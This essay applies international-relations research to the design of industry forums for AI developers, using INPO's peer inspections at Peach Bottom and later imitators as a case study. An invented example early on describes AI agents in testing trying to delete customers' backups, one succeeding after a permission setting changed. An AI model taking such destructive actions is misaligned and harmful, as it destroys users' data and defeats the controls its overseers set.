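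Only Nishihara's explanation is purely about advantage. If China accepted real limits on its power and got nothing material in return, that would count against his view, but it wouldn't show that anyone had changed their mind, because China might have accepted the limits to improve its image. Concern for image is social influence if the aim is standing among other states, but ordinary self-interest if the aim is to stop neighbours from arming. Johnston therefore makes a stronger case that taking part in institutions affects conduct than that arguments do. An AI developer that shares incidents to win approval may choose the ones that make it look responsible.

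### From the delegate to the firm

A delegate who changes their mind at a forum still has to get their firm to act differently. An invented case shows how that step could fail. During a test, a developer's AI agent tries to delete a customer's backups, and a permission setting blocks it. Nobody outside the company knows. At the next forum meeting, an engineer from a rival proposes that members tell one another about such near misses within ten working days.

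The developer's delegate, a safety researcher, is sceptical because she thinks most near misses are noise. The engineer describes three blocked deletions at his own company, followed by a fourth that succeeded because somebody had changed the setting. She searches her company's logs, finds two similar cases, and changes her mind. The proposal could have failed even at this stage. She might have had instructions to oppose it, or she might have listened politely and never checked the logs. She might also leave the company before acting on her new view. Ukrainian campaigners welcomed the appointment of an ally, Serhiy Holovaty, as justice minister in 1995, but he was out of office within two years.

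Next she needs approval from people who weren't at the meeting. The company's chief lawyer worries that a plaintiff could obtain the reports. The head of product doesn't want engineers to spend time writing them, and the chief executive fears a leak during a funding round. Checkel's conditions helped to persuade the researcher, but most of them now work against her. The lawyer sees this as an old problem about disclosing damaging facts and has firm views on it. She is also junior to him and has ten minutes at the end of a meeting to make her case.

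Management may still agree for other reasons. The chief executive might not want to be the only one to refuse, or might copy a rival's policy. The researcher can also cite the forum's proposal to strengthen her case inside the company. Finnemore and Sikkink describe campaigners who hold a minority position at home using international norms in this way. Johnston also notes a standard explanation in which an institution strengthens one domestic group against another without changing what either wants. Similarly, a forum could give a company's safety team more influence even if the lawyer never changes his mind. He might then accept the policy but limit it to cases in which serious harm was certain, which would exclude most near misses.

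The last step is to make reporting routine. Somebody has to decide what counts as an incident, build a form, and assure engineers that they won't be punished for using it. Otherwise, nobody will file reports, even though the company has a policy.

Something similar happened in Ukraine. The officials who had accepted the new ideas about rights did little to ensure that the bureaucracy could carry them out, and the country went from a star pupil of the Council of Europe to a "problem child". Checkel blames the concentration of power in the state, which let a few officials change the law after changing their own minds but left few people outside government able to press them to implement it. A company controlled by its founder might have the same strength and weakness. One conversation could change its policy, but nobody would have the power to object if the policy then had no effect.

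The choice of staff also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research on the clean-up of the Mediterranean, where ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with other ecologists. At the World Bank, by contrast, many economists resisted anti-poverty projects whose benefits they couldn't quantify. Near-miss reports would probably get more support from engineers who investigate failures than from lawyers whose job is to limit liability.

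If proposals have a 50% chance of getting through each of the three steps, only one in eight will reach routine practice. The figure is illustrative, but it shows why a forum can have lively, sincere meetings and little effect on its members.

The comparison with diplomats is more reliable for the first step than for the later ones, because delegates are individuals talking in a room in both cases, and much of the research behind Checkel's conditions concerns individuals and small groups. Companies differ from states in ways that could help or hinder a norm. A chief executive can give orders to departments across the company, which a foreign minister cannot do with other ministries. Researchers also take their opinions with them when they change employers, whereas diplomats rarely go to work for another country.

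Competition may also make emulation stronger among firms than among states. Johnston points out that states now seldom disappear, even when they fail to copy more successful ones. Firms do go out of business, so they have more reason to copy the leader. But they will copy whatever seems to have made the leader successful, which may have been speed rather than caution.

### Is persuasion self-interest in disguise?

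Sceptics would say that the researcher's change of mind didn't matter, and that the company agreed to share near misses because it had something to gain. In *International Security Institutions*, Duffield sets out the equivalent argument about states, which is that institutions reflect the interests of their most powerful members, who ignore the rules when these become inconvenient. Agreements also tend to require little change. American and Soviet arms treaties rarely made either side alter its military plans much. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, but compliance was poor. A forum's near-miss rule might similarly cover only what its members already record.

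States worry that an agreement will help a rival more than it helps them, but Duffield replies that some agreements improve everybody's security without changing the balance of power. Near-miss sharing could work like this if a report described the weakness without revealing much about the product. Firms could then cooperate more deeply than the sceptics expect, though not necessarily because of persuasion.

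Checkel addresses that question more directly, and concludes that self-interest can explain why Ukraine took up the issue of national minorities, while the Council of Europe's norms explain much of what it decided. Ukraine had an interest in closer ties with Europe as a counterweight to Russia, and that alone could have led it to adopt European rules. But he says much of the change in officials' views came in 1993 and early 1994, when the government was still debating neutrality and had not yet decided to seek closer ties with the West. Ukraine also needed some policy towards its large national minorities, but Croatia, Hungary and Latvia had minorities too and treated them differently.

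The timing is good evidence against the simplest version of the sceptics' case, although officials may have realised before their government did that Ukraine would need European support. Checkel, quoting the political scientist Ian Hurd, also argues that people can always invent a self-interested reason for an action, so finding one proves nothing. That is fair, but people can usually invent an explanation based on persuasion too.

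Self-interest and persuasion can be told apart when incentives change and arguments don't, or the reverse. If the developer starts sharing near misses when an insurer offers a discount for it, and stops when the discount ends, self-interest is the better explanation, whatever the delegate says about the quality of the discussion. Persuasion is the better explanation if the developer starts after hearing the engineer's account of the deleted backups, with no discount on offer, and continues after a new chief lawyer objects to the cost.

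## How do membership, mandate, decision rules and authority affect the result?

A forum's founders decide who may join, what members discuss, how they vote and what happens to a member that breaks a rule. These choices affect what people will say and whether anyone acts on it. The engineer who described his company's deleted backups to a few fellow researchers might have kept quiet in front of 100 companies or an inspector.

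*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) compares institutions by five features: membership, the scope of the issues they cover, how far a single body carries out the main tasks, who controls decisions, and how easily the rules adapt. It assumes that states design institutions to serve their own goals, so an institution is often weak because its members wanted it to be.

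That premise makes it hard to tell whether a forum's design caused its results. Suppose six developers that already intend to report incidents promptly found a forum with strict deadlines, and six others that don't intend to report found one with vague deadlines. Because of this selection effect among forums rather than among firms, the strict forum will have the better record even if neither forum changes its members' behavior.

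*Rational Design* (2001), the closing article of the same project, compared the project's predictions with eight case studies. Nearly 70 per cent of the findings strongly supported the predictions and about 11 per cent strongly contradicted them. But the case studies tested whether states with a given problem choose a given design, not whether the design then changes what states do. Answers to the second question rest mostly on reasoning, with some evidence from parliaments and international organisations.

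### Small and private, or large and visible?

Economists usually expect small groups to cooperate better, because free-riding gets worse as numbers grow. Johnston argues that persuasion and social influence both call this view into question. Social influence can work better with a bigger audience, since a developer that reports an incident late embarrasses itself in front of 99 other companies in a forum of 100, but only two in a forum of three. Persuasion does need a small group, because people have to trust one another enough to admit doubts and need time to answer objections. These reasons have little to do with free-riding.

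If so, the two processes work best under nearly opposite rules. The table is an inference from how each process works.

| Feature | Favours persuasion | Favours social influence |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A few firms whose experts respect one another | Many firms whose opinion matters to the members |
| Voice | More time for whoever knows most | Equal time, so every firm has to state a position |
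| Decision rule | Consensus after discussion | Recorded votes |
| Mandate | Working out why incidents happen | Setting obligations and comparing performance |
| Delegates' autonomy | Freedom to change their minds in the meeting | Instructions from management, so the delegate's position counts as the firm's |
| Visibility | Private discussion | Conduct on view to other members |

Research on parliaments gives some support to the middle column. Rethink Priorities' *Deliberation may improve decision making* describes an analysis by Steiner and colleagues (2004) of 4,488 speeches in German, Swiss and American parliamentary debates. Members of parliament treated one another with more respect under Switzerland's grand coalitions, in which the main parties govern together. The review also lists secrecy and low party discipline among the conditions for good debate. Party discipline resembles the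 instructions a company gives its delegate. However, the list also includes issues on which parties are not far apart, so calm discussion may be due more to an easy subject than to secrecy.

International organisations show a similar pattern in their rules. *Constitutions of international organisations* compares more than 110 of them and finds that rules for fostering discussion are most pronounced in the small ones. This finding covers only the rules the founders wrote. In practice, delegates in a large organisation may still argue for longer because they disagree about more.

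The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the security forum organised around it have most of the features that should favour persuasion. Acharya (2011), in *Asian Regional Institutions and the Possibilities for Socializing the Behavior of States*, examines how Viet Nam, China and India behaved after joining ASEAN or the wider bodies modelled on it. He concludes that they cooperated in substantially new ways, although their interests and values did not change permanently. They were therefore not fully persuaded, but they did more than go along with a group they disagreed with. Acharya also says there is no danger of backtracking. This is harder to accept, because if the newcomers' interests are much as they were, a change in circumstances could bring the old conduct back. He acknowledges that he belongs to the school of thought whose work he is assessing.

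Writing about human-rights treaties in *How to Influence States*, Goodman and Jinks (2004) distinguish coercion, persuasion and acculturation, which is close to what Johnston calls social influence. They argue that each calls for different choices about whether to attach conditions to membership, how precise to make obligations and how to enforce them. For example, an AI forum that relies on penalties has reason to exclude a developer with a poor safety record until it complies, because a member that breaks the rules from the first day makes the penalties less credible. If the forum relies on peer pressure instead, it has reason to admit the developer, which needs contact with the other members to feel their disapproval.

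A forum could combine the two designs. A small technical group would work out a reporting deadline in private, and a larger assembly would hear each year which developers had met it. The technical group would have to keep its discussions out of that annual comparison, or its members would start to speak more guardedly.

### Forums as clubs

A strict forum has to offer firms something they can't get outside it. Koremenos and colleagues draw on the economic theory of clubs, which share a benefit among members and deny it to everyone else. This exclusion gives firms a reason to meet the requirements of membership. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash apply this idea to voluntary environmental programmes. In their account, the benefit is a good reputation with customers, regulators and neighbours, which monitoring protects.

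In the earlier example, none of the six firms would install the safety control alone. Suppose a forum certifies firms that have the control, and customers' preference for such firms is worth 6 a year to each certified firm. A certified firm then gains 6 from having fewer incidents and 6 from certification. After paying 10 for the control, it is 2 better off than if it had stayed outside without it, so it no longer gains by free-riding.

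A member gains even more by skipping the control but keeping its certificate, which leaves it 4 ahead of the honest members. In time, customers notice that certified firms have too many incidents. Suppose the value of the good name falls in proportion to the share of members that cheat. Once half of them cheat, the good name is worth only 3, and an honest member is 1 worse off than if it had never joined. Honest firms gain from staying only while at least two-thirds of members have the control. Below that share, honest firms leave, the cheats stay, and the certificate soon becomes worthless.

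Monitoring keeps that share up. If the forum expels a firm for ten years for cheating, the firm loses the 2 a year that honest membership was worth, or 20 in total if later years count as much as the current one. Inspectors then need to catch one cheat in five to make cheating unprofitable. If expulsion lasts only two years, the firm loses 4, and inspectors would have to catch every cheat.

A forum's good reputation must also benefit only its members. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, did not meet this condition, because outsiders benefited from its reputation as much as members did. Customers who can't tell members from non-members have no reason to pay members more.

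### Small and strict, or broad and weak?

Koremenos and colleagues predicted that institutions would restrict membership more tightly when members were more tempted to cheat. One reason, which they take from George Downs and David Rocke, is that an unreliable member does harm beyond its own cheating. The others have to stop cooperating with one another to punish it whenever it breaks the agreement.

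All three case studies that tested this prediction contradicted it, two of them with qualifications. Koremenos and colleagues observe that states rarely expel a member from an international institution, so the threat of exclusion can't have much effect. One of the three cases concerned pollution that crosses borders. If German factories dump chemicals in a river and the Dutch suffer downstream, an agreement that leaves Germany out doesn't help the Dutch. Likewise, a forum on AI agents that break into other companies' systems does little good if it excludes the developer whose agents do so most often.

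Membership rules mattered in the case studies because they helped members learn what to expect of one another. A study of alliances by Andrew Kydd found that conditions of entry help existing members pick out good partners. Similarly, a developer that lets the forum examine its incident records before admission gives the other members some evidence of its intentions, since a firm with much to hide would probably refuse. James Morrow's study of treaties on prisoners of war found that wide membership was useful because states signalled by joining that they accepted common rules, so each knew what to expect of the others.

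How selective a forum of AI developers should be about membership depends on its purpose. If it issues a certificate that customers rely on, it needs strict entry requirements, because one bad member makes the certificate less valuable for everyone. Broad membership is necessary for sharing warnings about a weakness common to many systems, since developers outside the forum won't receive them. A forum that does both could share warnings with any developer and certify only those that pass an inspection.

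### Six firms vote on a deadline

Suppose six developers want a deadline for reporting incidents to one another. The shortest deadlines they would accept are 2, 4, 7, 15, 30 and 60 days. Each would also accept a longer deadline, but prefers the shortest one it finds acceptable. Without an agreement, they report nothing. All six want a rule, but they disagree about which one. Koremenos and colleagues call this a distribution problem and distinguish it from the temptation to break a rule once it exists.

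| Decision rule | Deadline | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 60 days | All six |
| Two-thirds vote | 15 days | Four; the other two may leave |
| A club of the three strictest | 7 days | Three, half the industry |

Under unanimity, the slowest firm controls the result, which is often what critics of voluntary forums mean by the lowest common denominator. But even the 60-day rule changes conduct here, because without it the firms would have stayed silent. The rule could also do harm if a firm that used to warn its rivals informally within a week started to treat 60 days as the proper time.

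Which result is best depends on how quickly other developers need the information. If attackers typically try a weakness on a second developer after ten days, reports on the fifteenth or sixtieth day come too late, and only the club of three protects anyone. If attackers take three months, the 60-day rule protects all six firms and the club protects three.

The two-thirds vote has another problem if firms can leave freely. Once the 30-day and 60-day firms have left, four remain, and a two-thirds majority takes three votes. Three firms would accept 7 days, so they can tighten the rule and drive out the 15-day firm. Two of the remaining three firms are then enough to set a 4-day deadline, which drives out the 7-day firm and leaves only two members. Real firms would probably foresee this and stop at 15 days, but to be safe they could require unanimity to tighten any rule they have already adopted.

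Unequal votes change the result again. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank give more votes to larger economies, which also provide their capital. If the developers voted in proportion to what they paid, and the 30-day firm held 30 per cent of the votes and the 60-day firm 25 per cent, the other four would hold 45 per cent between them. They would need the 30-day firm's votes to reach two-thirds, so the deadline would be 30 days.

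So far the firms' limits have been treated as fixed, but discussion can change them. The 60-day firm may want two months because its lawyers think a report must explain the cause of the incident. If it learns that the first report only has to disclose that something happened, it might accept 15 days. Under unanimity, the other members have a strong reason to make that argument because they need the firm's vote, whereas under a two-thirds rule they can outvote it. Consensus therefore produces weak rules when nobody changes their mind, but it also gives members more reason to persuade one another.

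The stricter firms needn't persuade everyone directly. *Consensus building*, an economic model of how a sponsor wins a group's approval, describes "persuasion cascades" in which members who agree sway the rest. If the 60-day firm respects the 30-day firm's engineers, the stricter firms should talk to those engineers first. The sponsor in the model does better when members have more in common, which is another reason to expect easier agreement in a small forum of similar laboratories.

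The developers could also make the rule more flexible. International trade rules have escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend an obligation when something unexpected happens. The forum could likewise set a 15-day deadline but let a member ask for up to 60 days if it gives a reason. The two slowest firms might then stay. The other members would also see how often each firm asked for more time, which they would not learn under a plain 60-day rule.

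Members could also trade concessions on different subjects. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed to give up nuclear weapons. A forum might offer the slowest firms help with investigating incidents if they accept a shorter deadline. This works only if the forum's mandate covers such help.

### Learning, setting standards and judging

A forum's mandate may be to help members learn from failures, to set standards, or to judge whether members meet them. When a forum combines these tasks, members speak differently because their listeners have power over them. Combining them can still help, since a forum that has studied many incidents ought to write better standards and spot poor practice sooner.

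Suppose a developer has had a near miss that nobody outside the company knows about. Describing it to the forum would bring advice worth 3 to the company. If the forum only helps members learn, the company describes the near miss. If the forum also rates its members, there may be a one-in-ten chance that the disclosure lowers the company's rating, a loss of 50. The expected loss is 5, more than the advice is worth, so the company says nothing.

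Companies may still report near misses to a body that judges them if that body can also discover near misses itself. If inspectors would discover 30 per cent of concealed near misses, and the company would lose 20 each time they did, concealing one would lose it 6 on average. Reporting one loses it 5 and gains it 3, a net loss of only 2, so the company reports. It would do better still if it stopped searching its logs, so the inspectors would have to check how the company looks for incidents as well as which ones it reports.

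A forum without strong inspectors is safer if it keeps learning from incidents separate from judging firms, with different staff for each and a rule that a voluntary report can't be used against the firm that made it. In American aviation, for example, NASA receives confidential safety reports and has no power to punish the pilots who send them. The section on when competitors tell one another about their failures covers how these systems work.

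Setting standards can also interfere with learning. When a company describes an expensive precaution, its rivals may propose making it compulsory, or the company may hope they will because it has already paid for it. Either way, its delegate has a reason to slant the description. Managers are also likely to give delegates firm instructions when the discussion can end in a binding rule, and delegates under instructions are harder to persuade.

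### The ladder of authority

A forum's powers over its members can be ranked by how much each requires of the forum. Members have a way of getting around each one.

| Authority | What the forum needs | How a member can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Convening meetings | A few staff, and legal advice on what competitors may discuss | Send a delegate with no influence at home |
| Collecting data | Shared definitions, secure storage and a confidentiality agreement | Record little, or define incidents narrowly |
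| Inspecting | Technical experts, and access to logs, systems and employees | Delay access, or show only the best-run team |
| Rating | Common criteria, and enough inspections to compare firms | Work only on what earns points |
| Publishing findings | Members' consent in a contract, and money for lawyers | Tell the inspectors less |
| Expelling | A vote the accused can't veto, and a membership worth keeping | Resign first |
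| Stopping work | A law, or a contract that courts will enforce | Go to court, or move the work elsewhere |

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing is at the two lowest levels. SAFE's draft would provide for making recommendations as well as collecting reports. American nuclear operators went further and accepted peer inspections of their plants. The next section examines why.

A central body can be useful even with little authority. Koremenos and colleagues describe collecting information as the least intrusive task that members can give one. The IMF, for example, gathers and publishes figures on its members' international payments so that each country doesn't have to collect them itself. In the case studies, central bodies mattered mainly for communication and coordination, and Koremenos and colleagues warn against equating a central role with strength. A highly formal organization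 may also have only a small central role. They give the example of the International Labour Organization, which carries out few important tasks centrally.

Inspection is the biggest step for AI developers. Until a forum can inspect its members, they decide what it knows. An inspector has to read logs that may contain customers' data and details of unreleased models, and most people who can understand those logs work for the firms under inspection or their rivals. A forum could borrow engineers from members for a few weeks at a time, but each firm would then have to open its systems to a competitor's employee. Permanent inspectors avoid this problem, but they cost more and their technical knowledge can go out of date.

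The body that declares a violation can leave the punishment to others. Under the postwar trade agreement GATT, a panel could find that a country had broken the rules, and the injured country could then retaliate within set limits. A forum could similarly tell insurers or business customers that a developer had failed an inspection and let them decide how to respond. As Koremenos and colleagues point out, this works only if those expected to impose the penalty have a reason to. A cloud company that earns a lot from renting computers to the developer would therefore be a poor choice.

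Members sometimes want a forum to have more authority over them. A United Nations agency already dealt with patents and copyright, but the countries that produce most patents moved the issue to the World Trade Organization because it offered better enforcement. They expected to gain from strict rules because other countries would have to follow them too. Developers that already spend heavily on safety may want inspections for the same reason.

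### Money, staff and exit

A forum may have the right to inspect and still lack the independence to use it. Control depends on how the forum raises its money and chooses its officials, as well as on its voting rules. If six members each pay a sixth of the budget, the forum can survive a resignation. But if one member pays half, its managers can influence a report without asking for anything, because the staff know the forum would lose half its budget if that member left. Members could reduce this influence by paying several years in advance, or by giving an outside board control of the money.

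Staff on loan from a member have a similar problem, since they may be rating the company they will return to. People hired from outside don't have that problem, but they know less about the industry, so their investigations may cost more, as the government's did in Van Koten and Ortmann's experiment. A compromise is to let members nominate technical staff and have outsiders appoint the director, who decides what goes into a report.

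Free exit limits the penalties a forum can impose, as the six-firm example showed, but members may stay anyway. Drezner, in *The Interaction of International and Domestic Institutions*, argues that threats to leave an established international regime are often empty. Domestic groups complain about the rules, but their complaints rarely lead to action. He notes, for example, that few countries defect from economic sanctions backed by an international organisation, whereas sanctions without such backing easily collapse.

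Drezner's evidence concerns governments, whose commitments are hard to reverse when several branches of the state share power, whereas a chief executive can withdraw a company from a forum by letter. But part of his explanation could apply to companies. Some international bodies gain a legitimacy that their members lack on their own, either from a reputation for expertise or from recognition that they can set global standards. If customers and regulators come to see a forum that way, leaving it will reflect badly on a company. A new forum doesn't yet have that legitimacy, so members can leave with the least damage to their reputations in its early years, when the forum is most vulnerable to losing them.

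If a notice period keeps a member's duties in force for twelve months after it resigns, a developer can't avoid reporting a breach by resigning as soon as it discovers one. The developer would have to agree to this notice period by contract when it joins, before it knows whether it will want to leave.

Founders' first choices are also likely to last. Japan and Germany still have no permanent seats on the UN Security Council because they have been unable to reverse a decision that the victors made in 1944–45. If six developers give themselves vetoes today, they may keep those vetoes long after other companies have overtaken them. Commodity agreements avoid this by expiring, typically after five to seven years, so that members have to negotiate again. An expiry date would give newcomers to a forum a chance to change the rules, but it would also tempt members to cheat if they doubted that they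 would renew the agreement.

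## Why did nuclear operators accept inspection by their peers?

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a relief valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A valve had stuck open similarly at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the staff at Three Mile Island. The public and the regulators turned against the whole industry, and its profits and expansion suffered (Trout, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025). President Jimmy Carter set up a panel on the accident, and the industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the panel's recommendation (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

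Fear of another accident explains why operators wanted a common norm, but not why each of them let engineers from other companies into its control rooms. One reason is that they hardly competed. Most were local monopolies, and state regulators set their prices and usually let them recover reasonable safety costs from customers. An operator could therefore show visiting engineers how it trained its staff without losing customers to their companies.

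The operators also controlled the inspectors. When INPO described its organisation to the US government, twelve chief executives and two presidents of member utilities sat on INPO's board. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* mentions a council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the industry, but its role is only advisory. Inspection findings stay confidential.

A shared reputation can also lead firms to help one another hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Trout reports that other plant owners then pressed the two companies to settle, and the case ended abruptly.

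### How an evaluation works

INPO usually sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other utilities, who watch the staff at work and compare what they see with INPO's written objectives. In the 1985 evaluation of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for example, one objective was that managers should monitor daily work. The evaluators found that managers weren't involved enough, and recommended that they spend more time observing operations and maintenance. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting, and INPO gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

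The ratings matter most when the chief executives meet. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of INPO, describes a closed session where the executives learn how each plant scored. Trout, drawing on Rees, says that INPO relies mostly on this kind of peer pressure. This pressure resembles what Johnston calls social influence, because the executives hear the scores in front of the people whose respect they want.

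Leaving INPO would be expensive. Operators insure their plants with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which is owned by its policyholders. NEIL sells policies only to INPO members, and INPO's evaluations affect the premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can also shut a plant down. Its chair, David Wright, spoke at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025 (*Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, Nuclear News, 2026).

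Reddy, who writes about insurance for AI, gives another reason for operators to watch one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, every operator has to contribute if an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. But this duty was evidently not enough to make operators regulate themselves. Trout points out that Congress created it in 1975, and operators set up no effective self-regulatory body until after Three Mile Island.

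### What INPO saw at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric Company ran the two reactors at Peach Bottom. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a private letter recounting the history of the plant's problems, and the company forwarded it to the NRC (Philadelphia Electric Company, 1988). The letter gives INPO's side of a bitter dispute, but it dates each warning and names who received it.

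In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found clear evidence of decline and told the chief executive and the chief operating officer that supervision and standards were weak. INPO returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO wrote to the chief executive again. In April 1986 Pate met the two executives privately about a recent mistake with the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power. The operators had received no training on similar mistakes at other plants.

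The company responded with an improvement programme in 1985 and a more comprehensive one the following year. It also hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. After an evaluation in October 1986, INPO raised the rating to 4.

The government was pressing the company too. In June 1986 the NRC fined it $200,000 for a series of errors by licensed operators and criticised the staff's complacency. The NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately that November.

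On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. This was 27 months after the first INPO warning mentioned in the letter. The General Electric engineers had told the company's managers about the operators' conduct and, when that achieved nothing, had told the NRC. Witnesses later described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

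The chief executive then asked INPO for help, and it formed a panel of five advisers from the industry. But the company kept blaming the plant's staff. In August Pate told a committee of the board that improvements would probably not last, because head office had not changed. INPO gave the plant another 5 after its September evaluation. When INPO's team reported more problems in October, the chief executive asked why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation of the sleeping, and the chief operating officer relented only after a long phone call from Pate.

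In a letter of January 1988, Pate wrote that operators, supervisors and the plant manager had lost their jobs or faced other measures, while apparently nobody at head office had. He asked the Philadelphia Electric Company to give copies to the NRC, the insurer and the utilities that owned part of the plant. The company sent the NRC its copy on 29 January, saying the letter raised no new substantive issues. In the company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*, the chief executive told employees that changes in a company's culture "must start at the very top". He and the chief operating officer left that year, and the reactors restarted in 1989.

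Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. This appears to refer to Peach Bottom. If so, "leaking" is the wrong word for the letter, because INPO openly asked the company to hand it over.

### Did peers or the state move the operator?

Peer pressure alone didn't fix Peach Bottom. The chief executive had received the worst possible rating and repeated private warnings, and the company responded with programmes that left the operators' behaviour largely unchanged. The link to insurance didn't help much either. Since November 1984, the company had directed INPO to send the insurer a copy of every evaluation, but Pate's letter records no action by the insurer.

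The NRC's private meetings and fine were no more successful. Its shutdown order was different because the plant could earn nothing until the agency approved a restart. Even so, the company's leaders stayed in place for months. INPO then told the board that a recovery under the same managers would fail, and asked the company to tell the NRC the same.

Most plausibly, the state made delay expensive and INPO directed the pressure at the people responsible. INPO's part may have been smaller than this suggests. In September 1987, the NRC had already rejected the company's attempt to blame only the plant, so it might have forced the same changes without INPO's letter.

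Peach Bottom is also an unrepresentative case. If a chief executive quietly repairs a plant because of a poor rating, the public never hears about it. People know about Peach Bottom because private pressure failed there, so it can't show how often such pressure works.

The case does show that periodic visits can miss serious problems. INPO raised the plant's rating five months before the shutdown, and operators are unlikely to sleep while evaluators are watching. The General Electric engineers saw more because they were there on ordinary shifts. Pate thought the operators had probably behaved worse because they resented these outsiders, and he warned the company against adding more monitors outside the normal chain of command. He was reasonably concerned about weakening managers' responsibility, but without the engineers the sleeping might have continued.

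### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. A common measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a reactor produces as a share of what it could produce at full power all year. The average was about 56 per cent in 1980, 58 in 1985, 66 in 1990 and 88 in 2000, according to federal statistics. By the industry's count, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the early 2000s.

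The timing makes it hard to credit INPO with most of the improvement. The capacity factor barely moved in INPO's first five years and rose fastest in the 1990s. Habits may take a long time to change, but the industry was also changing in other ways. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had orders to put safety at existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones, as the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) notes. Operators installed new equipment and gained years of experience. In the late 1990s, many states opened electricity generation to competition, and companies that specialised in running reactors bought plants from local utilities. Owners who sold power at market prices had a stronger reason to keep their reactors running.

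Even the industry's own lobby, the Nuclear Energy Institute, doesn't give INPO sole credit for two decades of improvement. Its 2020 paper, *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, credits other factors too, including the utilities' own culture, the NRC and rules that focus on the largest risks.

The best evidence that INPO itself had an effect is a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that the study concluded INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members under the same regulator.

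Many of INPO's recommendations may also have paid for themselves. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so seven a year would cost the owner $70 million per reactor. In the six-firm example, a control that saved its owner more than it cost needed no forum to enforce it. INPO may still have helped by showing managers which practices worked and how far their plants lagged behind others, but that is easier than getting a firm to accept a loss for the industry's sake.

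Neither reliability nor the absence of another meltdown proves that a plant is safe. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure. INPO's evaluations had not prevented this, and the NRC had let the plant run about six weeks past the date by which the agency originally wanted it inspected. Oversight by both INPO and the NRC is less reassuring if both accept the company's own account of its plant.

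Keeping the ratings secret also has a drawback. People living near Peach Bottom could not have known that it received the lowest rating in 1985. Confidentiality is supposed to make managers more candid with inspectors, but it did not guarantee candour here, since the company resisted showing INPO its own investigation.

### A world association with less behind it

The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 led operators around the world to create a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. Its members answer to many national regulators, and no single insurer makes membership a condition of cover. WANO therefore has to rely on persuasion and reputation more than INPO does.

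The owner of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant was a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) when a tsunami knocked out the plant's emergency power in March 2011 and three reactors melted down. At the time, WANO aimed to review each station about once every six years. The reviews focused on how staff ran a plant and largely left out its design, including whether the plant could withstand a large tsunami. After the accident, members agreed to reviews every four years and extended them to emergency preparedness and some aspects of design.

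Camacho writes that Fukushima halted an expected nuclear revival in the United States and spurred Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power. An accident on one continent can evidently hurt operators on another, but WANO strengthened its reviews only after the accident. Like WANO's members, American and Chinese developers in an AI forum would lack a common regulator.

### What happened when others copied the model

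The first big test outside the nuclear industry came after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing the worst offshore oil spill in American history. Pate and INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, explained their system to a presidential commission that August, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the commission, said that any similar body for the oil industry would have to work alongside strong federal regulation. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* concluded that the offshore industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, and that chief executives should also press their peers to improve.

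The commission recommended an industry safety institute, but did not want the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby, to run it. In 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute anyway. The centre accredits outside auditors, who check members' safety management systems, and publishes pooled incident figures. It doesn't send teams of peers to rate each company, so chief executives face nothing like INPO's closed session.

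The centre's effect on accidents is hard to establish. Pooled figures don't let outsiders compare companies. The government also made safety management systems compulsory at about the time the centre began work, so any improvement could be due to that rule.

Peer ratings might not have singled out BP, the company in charge of the well, before the explosion. BP said injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999, and the commission noted that BP's recent drilling record in the Gulf of Mexico was reportedly excellent. But earlier investigators had found that BP paid too little attention to the rarer failures that cause explosions. Inspectors who rate firms on common, minor accidents can easily miss the risk of a disaster.

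INPO is now having trouble recruiting within its own industry. Dozens of firms, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to another of the nine, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors.

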